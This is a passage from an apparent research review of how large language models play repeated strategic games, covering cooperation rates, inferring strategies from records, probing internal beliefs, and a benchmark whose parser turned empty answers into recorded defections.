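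The differences between models under repetition were small compared with the error margins. Average scores ranged from 50% for GPT-4o to 65% for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, with margins of 12 to 18 points. The gaps were clearer with mediation, where GPT-4o scored 24% and both versions of Gemini scored over 85%. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

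Tewolde and colleagues also report that changing the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation in repeated play. But they tried only 70%, 80% and 90%, and cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma can be stable from 50% upwards, so there is no theoretical reason to expect behaviour to change within that range. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a single tournament below the threshold for stable cooperation, which is a harder test of whether models respond to how long a game is likely to last. One of the two models in that tournament failed the test.

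### When success spreads

Selection raised cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games and eliminated it in the shortest games of Payne and Alloui-Cros. Both results fit the calculation with tit-for-tat and always defect. Reciprocators earn enough from one another to spread above the threshold, but defectors earn more below it. The near-perfect scores after selection depend on which models were available. The simulation let users switch only among the study's six players, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone entered a model trained to exploit the others. The researchers leave that question for later work.

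Cooperation may be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied populations in which players imitate strategies that earn more. With three recent models, the larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs for everyone. One likely reason is that a player who stops contributing to punish a defector in a large group also hurts those who cooperated, whereas in a pair the punishment falls only on the defector.

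### Predicting play in new situations

Tournaments take a lot of compute, and their results may not carry over to the next population. An approach that requires less is to observe a model in a few situations and predict its behaviour in others. Cuhel, Za and Panos tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 workshop study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Their method needs 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per model, and it predicted behaviour in held-out scenarios with an average R² of 0.51 and a best result of 0.70.

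R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. At an R² of 0.51, the typical error is about 30% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, and at 0.70 it is about 45% smaller. Predictions this accurate could help a company decide which situations to test more thoroughly, but they are too imprecise to replace the tests. The average R² across models is the right figure for planning, because nobody knows in advance whether a new model will be one of the predictable ones.

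In the same study, models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as with a copy of themselves. Cuhel and colleagues conclude that models cooperate with copies because they expect the other player to choose the same way, not out of loyalty. This expectation gives a player a reason to cooperate even in a single round, since two players who always make the same choice can only both cooperate or both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which tested signals that another player is similar, found that models differ drastically in how they respond to these signals. The prompt's description of the opponent can therefore change the result of a match between copies, by an amount that depends on the model.

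### The newest models

A search in December 2026 found no repeated-game tests of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. Studies published shortly before then used older models. For example, the only OpenAI model in the October 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues was GPT-5.2.

Newer models appear in related work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 took part in the card-game tournament of Shadarevian and colleagues, but each match was a single deal. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 applied strategies from written documents, acting as referees rather than players. *CLASHarness* (2026) had several agents with conflicting tasks work on computers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed about a quarter of its tests, but those tests don't measure how a model treats the same partner over many rounds of a game with fixed payoffs. The older results are a poor guide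 to how the newest models would play, because cooperation changed so much between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

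## The rules and beliefs behind the moves

A record of play contains a model's responses only to the situations that arose. If nobody defects in a match, the record can't show how either player would have responded to a defection. To find the rule behind the moves, researchers can present the missing situations to the model or look for the named rule that best fits the recorded moves. They can also look for the model's beliefs about its opponent in its written reasoning or in the activity inside the network.

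### Asking a model for its whole strategy

A memory-one rule consists of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Pal and colleagues measured these directly by putting each of the five situations to their models 50 times, writing an invented previous round into the prompt. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the prompt described the game's length only as "several rounds". The table shows how often each model cooperated, in percent.

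| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After the partner exploited it | After it exploited the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Claude's match a rule called *Forgiver*, which defects only in the round after its partner exploited it. Llama's are close to generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, and Gemini's are a noisy version of win-stay-lose-shift. GPT-5's fall between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so ordinary matches between them would show very little of how their rules differ.

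The percentages are not quite probabilities, because the researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5. At that setting, a model should give nearly the same answer each time, so Llama's 26% probably means that its two options were almost tied and tiny numerical differences between runs decided the answer. The rate could be quite different at an ordinary temperature.

The answers also depend on how much history the prompt contains. After its partner exploited it, Llama cooperated 13 times in 50 when the prompt showed only that round, 3 times when the prompt described that round as the first of the game, and 38 times when the prompt added an earlier round of mutual cooperation. With two rounds of history, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. Direct questions cover every possible history, including this one, which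 Claude's own play would never produce because it always defects right after a partner exploits it.

### How the strategies changed with the game

Researchers who know a whole strategy can calculate how it would do against any opponent. Pal and colleagues call a strategy a *partner* if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is an equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. All five strategies were partners in a game that never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were still equilibria when the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round.

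Claude's strategy, Forgiver, can fall just short of being an equilibrium. Forgiver punishes once and returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, so a permanent defector playing against it earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. That averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first. With a 99% chance of another round, the defector earns about 301 points on average and a steady cooperator earns 300. With a 50% chance, the defector earns 7.3 and the cooperator 6. Forgiver is not an equilibrium in either game, but in the longer one the defector gains only about 1 point on top of 300. The size of the possible gain is therefore more useful to know than whether the strategy is an equilibrium.

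The researchers next added the chance of the game ending to the prompt, using 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Claude's answers did not change. Llama switched from its generous strategy to grim trigger, or very nearly, at every level. Grim trigger is an equilibrium even at 50%. GPT-5 adjusted gradually. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 43 times in 50 when the chance of ending was 1% and 9 times in 50 when it was 50%. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the expected game grew shorter, but two tables in the study's supplement give different figures for this. At a 50% chance of ending, one lists 10 cooperative openings in 50 and the other lists 23. The tables also give different figures for GPT-4o.

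In another set of tests, cooperating gave the partner 10 points and took x points from the player. The threshold for grim trigger is then x/10, so x = 9 requires at least a 90% chance of another round. Claude gave the same answers at every x from 0 to 9. Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 50 in 50 at x = 0 to 5 in 50 at x = 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation but forgave less as x rose. How often Llama cooperated after a partner exploited it went up and down with no clear pattern, whereas theory predicts a steady fall.

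Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had a larger effect than most of these changes. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o then never opened with cooperation, although the original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time. Other studies, including one by Georgousis and colleagues, put a similar instruction in their standard prompts, so the strategies in the table may not apply to those experiments.

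### Calculated tournaments and real matches

Pal and colleagues calculated how the five strategies would score against one another in 15 versions of the game. Claude's strategy won 12 of these tournaments when strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 when they did not. It never finished below third. The researchers credit Forgiver for these results.

The competition was mild, though. In the basic version, four of the five models always open with cooperation, and all five keep cooperating once both players have done so. Scores can differ only because Gemini opens with defection 18% of the time, so a strategy does well by getting back to cooperation quickly. No permanent defector took part. Against one, Forgiver would average only half a point a round, compared with one point for always defecting.

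In the real ten-round matches described earlier, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. When the prompt instead specified at least ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated throughout as well.

Most of the other four models can probably work out that defection gives the higher payoff when no rounds follow. In a further test, the prompt described a single game with no further interaction. Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42, while Llama cooperated in all 50. But Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated in the tenth round of a ten-round game, which offers the same choice. They may have been returning nine rounds of cooperation, or they may not have linked the round number to the announced length.

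### Matching a record to a named rule

Most studies have only records of play, so researchers have to infer a rule from the moves. The ten-round record below shows why this is difficult. The rows under the two players show the move each rule would have prescribed, given the earlier moves.

| Round | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | D | C | C |
| Partner | C | D | D | C | C |
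| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

After four rounds, all five rules fit the player's moves. Round 5 eliminates always cooperate, and round 6 eliminates tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver fit all ten rounds. Another hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them, because they differ only after the player has exploited its partner, which never happens in this match.

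Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs of a ten-round dilemma in their main experiment. They compared each player's record with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Their software first finds every rule that fits exactly. It would report the record above as an exact and unique match with win-stay-lose-shift, because Forgiver isn't on the list. A unique match therefore means only that no other rule on the list fits exactly.

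Judging by the published label counts, about 60% of the 24,000 records from six models fitted none of the four rules, 17% fitted several and 23% fitted exactly one. For records that fitted no rule, a small neural network chose the most similar rule. The network supplied 94.6% of all tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of all win-stay-lose-shift labels. Only about 120 records fitted tit-for-tat alone. When several rules fitted, the network nearly always chose "always cooperate", even though a record of steady cooperation fits tit-for-tat just as well.

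The network is most accurate on play like its training data. Han and colleagues trained it on simulated players who followed one of the four rules, either without mistakes or with random mistakes in 5% of moves. It named the right rule for 98.5% of new records like these, but for only 81% when the simulated players made mistakes in 20% of moves. Records from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano were close to that 20% rate, departing from the nearest rule in about two rounds out of ten on average. The simulated players also faced opponents who moved at random, which produced every kind of situation, while two copies of a cooperative model playing each other produce few.

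A more basic problem is that the network must give every player one of the four names, even a player who follows a different rule. Its confidence shows only that the other three fit worse. In an earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, the same group planned to use high-confidence predictions to identify the strategies that models had adopted. Han and colleagues are more careful here, publishing the exact matches separately and describing the labels as resemblances.

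They also tried a description that needs no named rules. For each model, they measured how strongly its cooperation depended on its own last move and on its partner's. In all five main models, the player's own last move mattered more. This may be partly because the study pooled players told to be cooperative with players told to be selfish. Suppose half of a group always cooperates and the other half always defects. Nobody responds to anything, but in the pooled data every player who cooperated last time cooperates again, which looks like perfect dependence on one's own last move. Qwen3 235B did play very differently under the two instructions.

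### Recognising a rule and carrying it out

A model can get a player's overall move frequencies right without knowing the player's rule, and it can name the rule without being able to apply it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately. The language models read records of rock-paper-scissors matches between two scripted players, rather than playing themselves, and had to name both scripts from a list. Sixteen of the scripts choose moves at random with fixed frequencies. Of the other three, one copies the opponent's last move, one plays the move that beats it, and one plays the move that loses to it.

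All seven model versions identified the reactive scripts less often than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear for all but GPT-5. Accuracy usually fell as the researchers lengthened the records from 100 rounds to 1,000. A simple program named every script correctly at every length, so the records contained enough evidence to identify them. The program calculated how probable the observed moves would be under each script on the list and picked the script with the highest probability.

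Four of the versions also had to continue a match for 1,000 rounds. For 42% of the 282 scripts they misidentified, their overall move frequencies were still within about 2 percentage points of the right ones. For example, a script that copies an opponent who plays rock half the time will also play rock half the time, so a model that mistakes it for a random player who favours rock can still get the frequencies right.

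Early mistakes in a 1,000-round match can also lead to later ones. Wang and colleagues removed this problem by supplying the true record up to a given round and asking only for the next move. The last column covers the cases in which the model had identified the script correctly.

| Model | All cases | Script correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 89.5% |
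| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 93.3% | 97.2% |

A random guess would be right a third of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave the wrong next move in a third of the cases where it knew the rule, even though the rule required looking at only one previous move. Reasoning removed nearly all of these errors. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so its figure may understate its ability.

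Rules that look back two rounds were harder to follow. DeepSeek with reasoning, the only version tested, still usually recognised the scripts but followed their rules less consistently. In another test, which used sequences made from three different letters, most models lost track of the pattern when the next letter depended on the previous eight. Such a pattern is difficult to infer because there are 6,561 possible runs of eight letters. But giving the models the exact probabilities did not reliably fix the problem, so part of the problem was carrying out the rule.

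### Reading beliefs from internal activity

All the evidence above comes from what models write. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its repeated games, both players chose between two actions with known payoffs. The opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from the earlier rounds. The study also used a version of poker and a word game in which one player has a hidden identity.

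Researchers read the models' internal activity with *probes*. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers run many games in which they know the hidden fact, such as how often the opponent chooses action A. Without changing the language model, they set the probe's weights so that the sum predicts that fact as well as possible. They then test the probe on new games.

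Sobotka and colleagues applied their probes to the middle layers at the last piece of text before the model chose its move. They use "internal belief" to mean information that a probe can recover, not a belief in the everyday sense. They also asked the models the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five tests: the opponent's probabilities, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the hidden player's identity. The stated answers were more accurate only for the secret word in the word game, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the internal activity.

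This comparison favours the probes. A probe is trained on hundreds of games labelled with the right answers and can correct for any consistent bias in the model's activity, while the model has to answer without such training. Part of the gap may therefore come from how researchers ask the question, rather than from information in the model's activity that its answers leave out.

A probe might also be doing the inference itself, so the researchers trained the same type of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, without the language model. This predictor estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, because those probabilities are close to the share of rounds in which the opponent chose each action. In the repeated games, then, the probe's result shows little more than that the network had encoded the opponent's past moves. The evidence is stronger for the equilibrium,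 where only the predictor trained on raw facts stayed near chance.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's activity and see whether its moves change. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the models' activity towards a particular belief, this had only a weak effect on their moves. The models may make little use of these beliefs when choosing, or the probes may have found a pattern that correlates with the information but isn't the one the models use.

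The probes also revealed errors in the beliefs themselves. The first and most recent rounds influenced the beliefs too much. Over longer matches, the beliefs deviated further from *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

### From belief to move

Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that the probe recovered. The 95% is a share of games, so it does not show how often individual moves contradicted the belief.

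Some poor moves in these games don't depend on a belief about the opponent. In half of all two-by-two games with independent random payoffs, a given player has one action that is better whatever the opponent does. The paper's example prompt describes such a game, in which action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent, and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. Yet the player chooses A in rounds 2 and 8 of the printed history. If that history comes from a real match, predicting the opponent better would not have helped.

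When the researchers also wrote the recovered beliefs into the prompt, the models' moves followed those beliefs more closely, but the models did not consistently earn more. This was partly because they tended to choose one action letter over the other. Another likely cause is that the printed prompt requires a single letter with no reasoning, so the model has to work out and compare the average payoffs without writing anything down. A model that can reason first might be much better at using its beliefs to choose moves.

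### Beliefs inside a reasoning trace

Das and Dube studied a model that does reason first, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in the 250 matches against five scripts described earlier. They split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they interrupted with two multiple-choice questions, one about which script the opponent was following and one about the next move, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The questions listed possible opponents, which the model did not have during play, and this may make its beliefs look clearer than they were.

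In one round against the script that always cooperates, the model spent ten sentences repeating the prompt. It then noticed that the opponent nearly always cooperated, corrected itself several times, and identified the right script about halfway through. Within about five more sentences, it switched to defection. Across all the matches, changes in belief predicted later changes in the planned move better than changes in the planned move predicted later changes in belief. This is consistent with the model choosing its move based on its belief, but written arguments usually put the reason before the conclusion, so the order alone does not prove that the belief caused the move.

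The model typically settled on the opponent's identity 29% of the way through its reasoning against always defect, 40% against always cooperate and 88% against tit-for-tat. It settled on a move only at the very end. Against tit-for-tat, it spent much of its reasoning repeating the history, which left little room for working out what to do.

In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended up misidentifying its opponent's strategy. In 94.6% of these rounds, it had held the right answer at some earlier point. The model may sometimes have reasoned its way out of the right answer, but a model that switches among a few options over dozens of sentences will probably hit the right one at some point anyway. Also, when the history in the prompt showed only mutual defection, "always defect" was a reasonable guess.

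Misreading the opponent does not account for all of the model's losses. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the best move, the model gave cooperation an average probability of 35%. It had identified the opponent correctly in slightly more than half of these rounds. So even if it never cooperated after a wrong identification, it gave cooperation an average probability of less than 70% after a correct one, when it should have cooperated every time.

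Conversely, the model identified the random script only 26% of the time but still played well against it, because it tended to defect when unsure and defection is the best reply to a random opponent.

### Predicting before acting

If a model fails to use what it knows about its opponent, one remedy is to have it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. This helped GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes. Kang (2026) showed in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, in the long run, a player who predicts only the next move and picks the best reply for that round ends up close to an equilibrium of the stage game.

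In the battle of the sexes, such an equilibrium is a good result, because matching the other player earns more in the same round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it means mutual defection. Suppose a player perfectly predicts every move of a tit-for-tat opponent but ignores how its own move affects the next round. It always defects, because defecting earns more in the current round whichever move it expects. With the payoffs that Pal and colleagues used and a 90% chance of another round, it earns 14 points on average, while steady cooperation would have earned 30.

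To do better, a player has to predict the opponent's whole strategy and compare plans that run over many rounds. In Kang's version, the player keeps a set of possible opponent strategies and updates their probabilities after every round, then draws one at random according to those probabilities and plays the best plan against it. Kang proves that such players eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, so that neither player could gain much by switching strategies.

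The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The game has no end, and the players see all past moves.
- Each player starts by giving some probability to the way its opponent will really play, a condition known as a *grain of truth*.
- Players update their beliefs correctly, and their plans become nearly optimal for those beliefs.
- The game is not of a type in which learning and best replies can't go together. This excludes rock-paper-scissors, among others.

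The grain of truth is a strong condition. A player who considers only the four rules that Han and colleagues used could never learn that it faces Forgiver, which is not one of them. Current models also don't seem to update correctly. A player who does should identify an opponent better from 1,000 rounds than from 100, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested usually did worse with 1,000.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not give a number of rounds or select a good equilibrium. It covers only the situations that the players reach. Two players who defect forever satisfy it, even if each would have cooperated had the other done so first.

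Kang tested the predictions with copies of one small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games. The model played without help, with a prediction of the next move, or with the full procedure of sampling a strategy and planning against it. In theory, only players who plan ahead can be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, and the results matched. But the planning came from a procedure that Kang built around the model, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the procedure than for the paper's broader claim that ordinary reasoning models will reach equilibrium unaided.

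### Misreading, misusing and never finding out

To find out whether a model misread its opponent or failed to act on a correct reading, a researcher can give it the correct reading. If its play improves a great deal, misreading was the problem. GPT-5.4's losses in the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues came mainly from misreading, since it nearly always chose the best reply once it had its opponent's true beliefs. The errors that all seven model versions made in naming scripts from long records were also misreadings, because the models had the evidence in front of them.

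Other models understood their partner correctly but did not act on that understanding. GPT-4 predicted the alternating script but kept choosing its own favourite option. DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning identified the script but then got its own next move wrong. The open models in the probe study did not reliably earn more when the prompt contained their beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did not need to predict their partner in the last of ten rounds, because defection earned more whatever the partner did. If their aim was to collect points, their failure to defect was entirely a failure to choose the right action. Against tit-for-tat, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had trouble both understanding its partner and acting on what it understood.

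Some losses fit neither description, because the player never made the move that would have revealed the opponent's rule. GPT-4, for example, never tested whether the script that always cooperates would punish a defection. Two players stuck in mutual defection would instead have to test cooperation. While both keep defecting, tit-for-tat and always defect predict the same move, so even perfect Bayesian updating doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two rules.

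The only way out is to test the opponent, and in the matches of Das and Dube a test risked few points. With their payoffs and a 70% chance of another round, a player who keeps defecting earns another 3.3 points on average. The player could instead cooperate once, defect in the next round, and then cooperate for good if the opponent cooperated in that second round. Against always defect, this plan earns 1 point less than continued defection. Against tit-for-tat, it earns about 6.9 points, which is 3.6 more. Testing is therefore worthwhile whenever the player thinks there is more than a 22% chance that it faces tit-for-tat.

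## Errors in the measurements themselves

All of these measures depend on the recorded moves being the models' own choices. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark, many of the recorded moves came from the software instead. After releasing their results in March 2026, the researchers checked them against the raw transcripts and published a correction withdrawing several main findings.

The benchmark consists of 1,855 games between seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 Thinking. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a bluffing game, a sealed-bid auction and a word game in which two players try to say the same word. In a fifth game, one player gives a clue and predicts how confident the other will be about the answer.

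### How an empty answer became a defection

The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including the hidden reasoning that reasoning models produce before their visible answer. When Kimi K2 reached the limit while still reasoning, it returned an empty answer. The software found no move in it and recorded a defection. The game then continued as if Kimi K2 had chosen to defect, and the results did not distinguish this defection from a chosen one.

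This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. GPT-5-mini returned 19 empty answers, and the other models returned none. The table covers all seven models.

| Rounds | Empty answers | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation without empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 82 of 1,600 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 159 of 1,600 | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 202 of 1,600 | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 232 of 1,600 | 79.5% | 93.0% |
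| 9–10 | 239 of 1,600 | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 603 of 4,000 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

The whole gap between the last two columns comes from the empty answers. In rounds 9 and 10, the models gave 1,361 answers and cooperated in about 1,217 of them, or 89.4%. Dividing the same 1,217 by all 1,600 moves, including the empty ones, gives 76.1%.

Empty responses also explain why recorded cooperation declined. Kimi K2 made 256 moves in each pair of rounds. At most a third of these were empty at the start, but roughly nine in ten were empty by rounds 9 and 10, probably because a longer history gave the model more to reason about. Its recorded cooperation rate fell from 77% to 5% over the match. The first release described this decline as "strategic defection timing", and a player who built up trust and then betrayed it would have left a similar record.

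Removing the empty answers does not fully repair the data. If another model punished one of Kimi K2's false defections, that punishment stays in the last column because it was a real choice. The column also includes moves that the software picked out of Gemini 2.5 Flash's unfinished reasoning when the limit cut its answers short.

### The same silence in other games

When the parser found no answer, it recorded a default that depended on the game. In the bluffing game, the default was the lowest possible claim, which can never be a bluff. In the auction, it was half the item's value to the player, which is the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 therefore looked ruthless in the prisoner's dilemma, honest in the bluffing game and perfectly rational in the auction, when it had mostly given no answer. Defaults made up 99.5% of its moves in the bluffing game and 89% of its bids in the auction.

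A model could also fail often in one game and rarely in another. Default moves replaced 86% of GPT-5-mini's moves in the bluffing game but only 1% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the word game, the software sometimes recorded fragments of unfinished answers as moves, so "word" became the second most common word that two players had supposedly agreed on.

### How the error reached the other models

The researchers gave each model a rating in each game, similar to a chess rating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the six other models never won a match against Kimi K2, because it kept defecting and a player who does that cannot score lower than its opponent. When the researchers removed Kimi K2's games, the other models' ratings rose by 116 to 144 points. In the bluffing game, models had gained points by beating opponents whose moves were mostly defaults. Their ratings fell by 43 to 176 points when the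 researchers corrected for this.

Much of this shift is an artifact of the rating scale. The ratings in each game average 1,500, so removing one very highly rated player raises everyone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap between any two of the six models changed by at most 28 points, which is within the usual margin of error. Relative ratings changed more in the bluffing game, where Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 93 points relative to the average of the five remaining models and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash.

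These distortions undermined the first release's main finding, a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the clue game and the bluffing game. This suggested that models good at judging a partner's confidence were bad at outwitting an opponent. Part of the correlation came from a rating method that depended on the order of the games and counted matches between copies of the same model. With a better method, the correlation was −0.81.

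The researchers then dropped any model from a game if fewer than half of its moves there were valid. Only four models still had a rating in both games, and the correlation between their corrected ratings was −0.36, with a margin of error from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models are too few to settle the question, because there are only 24 ways to match one set of four ratings with another. Even a perfect ordering in either direction has a 2 in 24 (8.3%) chance of arising by luck, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

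Dropping the faulty models without recalculating the ratings would have made the error worse. With their original ratings, the same four models have a correlation of −0.98, because those ratings still include games against opponents whose moves the software had supplied. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now say that their data can't show whether there is a trade-off between the two abilities.

### The wrong target for bluffing

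In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6 and claims that value or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and if the claims tie, each player earns 1. A player who catches a bluff earns 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the other player earns 2.

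The researchers calculated an exact equilibrium for these payoffs. With equal probability, a player with a value of 1 claims 5 or 6, and a player with a value of 2 claims 3 or 4. Players with any other value claim it truthfully. Players set their threshold for challenging at 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and otherwise never challenge.

To see why challengers can't do better, consider a claim of 6. An honest 6 occurs with probability 1/6, and a player with a value of 1 claims 6 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. One third of these claims are therefore bluffs, and a challenge earns on average

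1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0.

The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5. Bluffers can't do better either. Each of the four claims occurs a quarter of the time, so a bluffer who raises a claim by one step earns an average of 0.75 more points from the comparison. But raising the claim also increases the chance of a challenge by 3/16, so the bluffer loses an average of 4 × 3/16 = 0.75 points.

In this equilibrium, players with a value of 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest never do. The bluffing rate is therefore 1/3 across all values and 2/3 among players with a value of 3 or less. The benchmark measured the rate in this lower group, so the right target is 2/3, although other equilibria may exist. The first release's target of 0.340 came from payoffs that the software never used.

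Parser defaults then made the models appear to converge on the wrong target. The parser replaced empty answers with default moves, which added hundreds of moves that could not be bluffs and lowered the recorded bluffing rate. In the lower group, that rate had fallen to 34.4% by rounds 9 and 10, and the first release reported that the models were converging on the equilibrium. Without the empty answers, the rate was 57% in the first two rounds, peaked at 64% and ended at 52%.

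Even a bluffing rate close to 2/3 would not show that a model was playing the equilibrium. Over the whole experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 73% of rounds where its value was 3 or less. But it bluffed 50% of the time with a value of 1, 82% with a value of 2 and 88% with a value of 3, while the equilibrium player never bluffs with a value of 3.

### A last round that nobody announced

The first release also used the wrong benchmark for cooperation. It described the prisoner's dilemma as ending at random after at most 15 rounds, with the maximum known to the players. Under those rules, backward induction predicts defection in every round, so the models' steady cooperation looked like a departure from rational play.

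Every match lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. A player who reaches round 15 without knowing it is the last still has a reason to protect future cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore no longer compare cooperation with any equilibrium. The equilibrium comparison does apply to Affonso's last-round results, because those prompts stated the number of rounds.

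### Four false zeros

The researchers tested the effect of wording by having copies of GPT-4o-mini and of Claude Haiku 4.5 play the bluffing game with three prompts. The original prompt tells players that they may bluff, a new one describes the game in formal academic language, and another new, minimal one gives little more than the payoffs. According to the first release, both models completely stopped bluffing under the two new prompts.

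These zeros came from the analysis. The software didn't save the history of play for the new prompts, and the program that calculated bluffing rates read its data from that history. With no data, it reported a rate of 0 instead of a missing value. The models' moves were in another file, and nearly all of them were valid.

| Model | Original prompt | Formal prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
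| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The correction reverses the result for GPT-4o-mini and removes the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from only ten games, but a rise from 8% to about 65% is far too large to be chance. The cause of the rise is less clear, because only the original prompt uses the word "bluff", and the new prompts list, in every round, the legal claims for the player's current value, which may draw attention to the higher claims.

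Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at a steady rate across prompts, but its rate differed between experiments. It bluffed in about 59% of these decisions, where it played copies of itself, and in 73% in the main experiment, where it mostly faced other models.

### Why lambda failed as a rationality score

The first release used λ, the quantal response parameter, to score how rationally each model played. Some of these scores reflected only the software's behavior. Kimi K2's λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, was fitted mainly to defections that the software recorded but the model never chose.

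The researchers ran a more demanding test of λ on the five language models with usable answers in the bluffing game. They fitted a quantal response model to 70% of the games and used it to predict whether a player with a value of 3 or less would bluff in the rest. They compared its predictions with those of a model with a constant bluffing rate. The scores below are average log probabilities, where higher is better and predicting a 50% chance every time scores −0.693. The fitted λ comes from a separate analysis of all claims.

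| Model | Bluffing rate | Fitted λ | Constant rate | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 | −0.363 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 | −0.605 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 | −0.608 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | −0.650 | −0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 | −0.620 | −0.693 |

Quantal response did little or no better than a coin toss for any of the five models, and the constant rate did better than quantal response for all of them. If λ measured rationality, GPT-4o-mini would be the most rational player here, even though it bluffed far less than an equilibrium player would.

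The main problem was that the models' choices didn't fit the quantal response formula, not that there was too little data. When the researchers simulated players who followed the formula, their method recovered λ well from as few as 18 games. One likely reason for the poor fit is that even the corrected λ values rely on the first release's payoffs, which reward a player for the size of its claim. The formula also assumes a fixed rule for how players update their expectations. The results therefore rule out this version of λ as a rationality score, but a version that used the game's real payoffs might predict better.

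### How other studies handle unreadable answers

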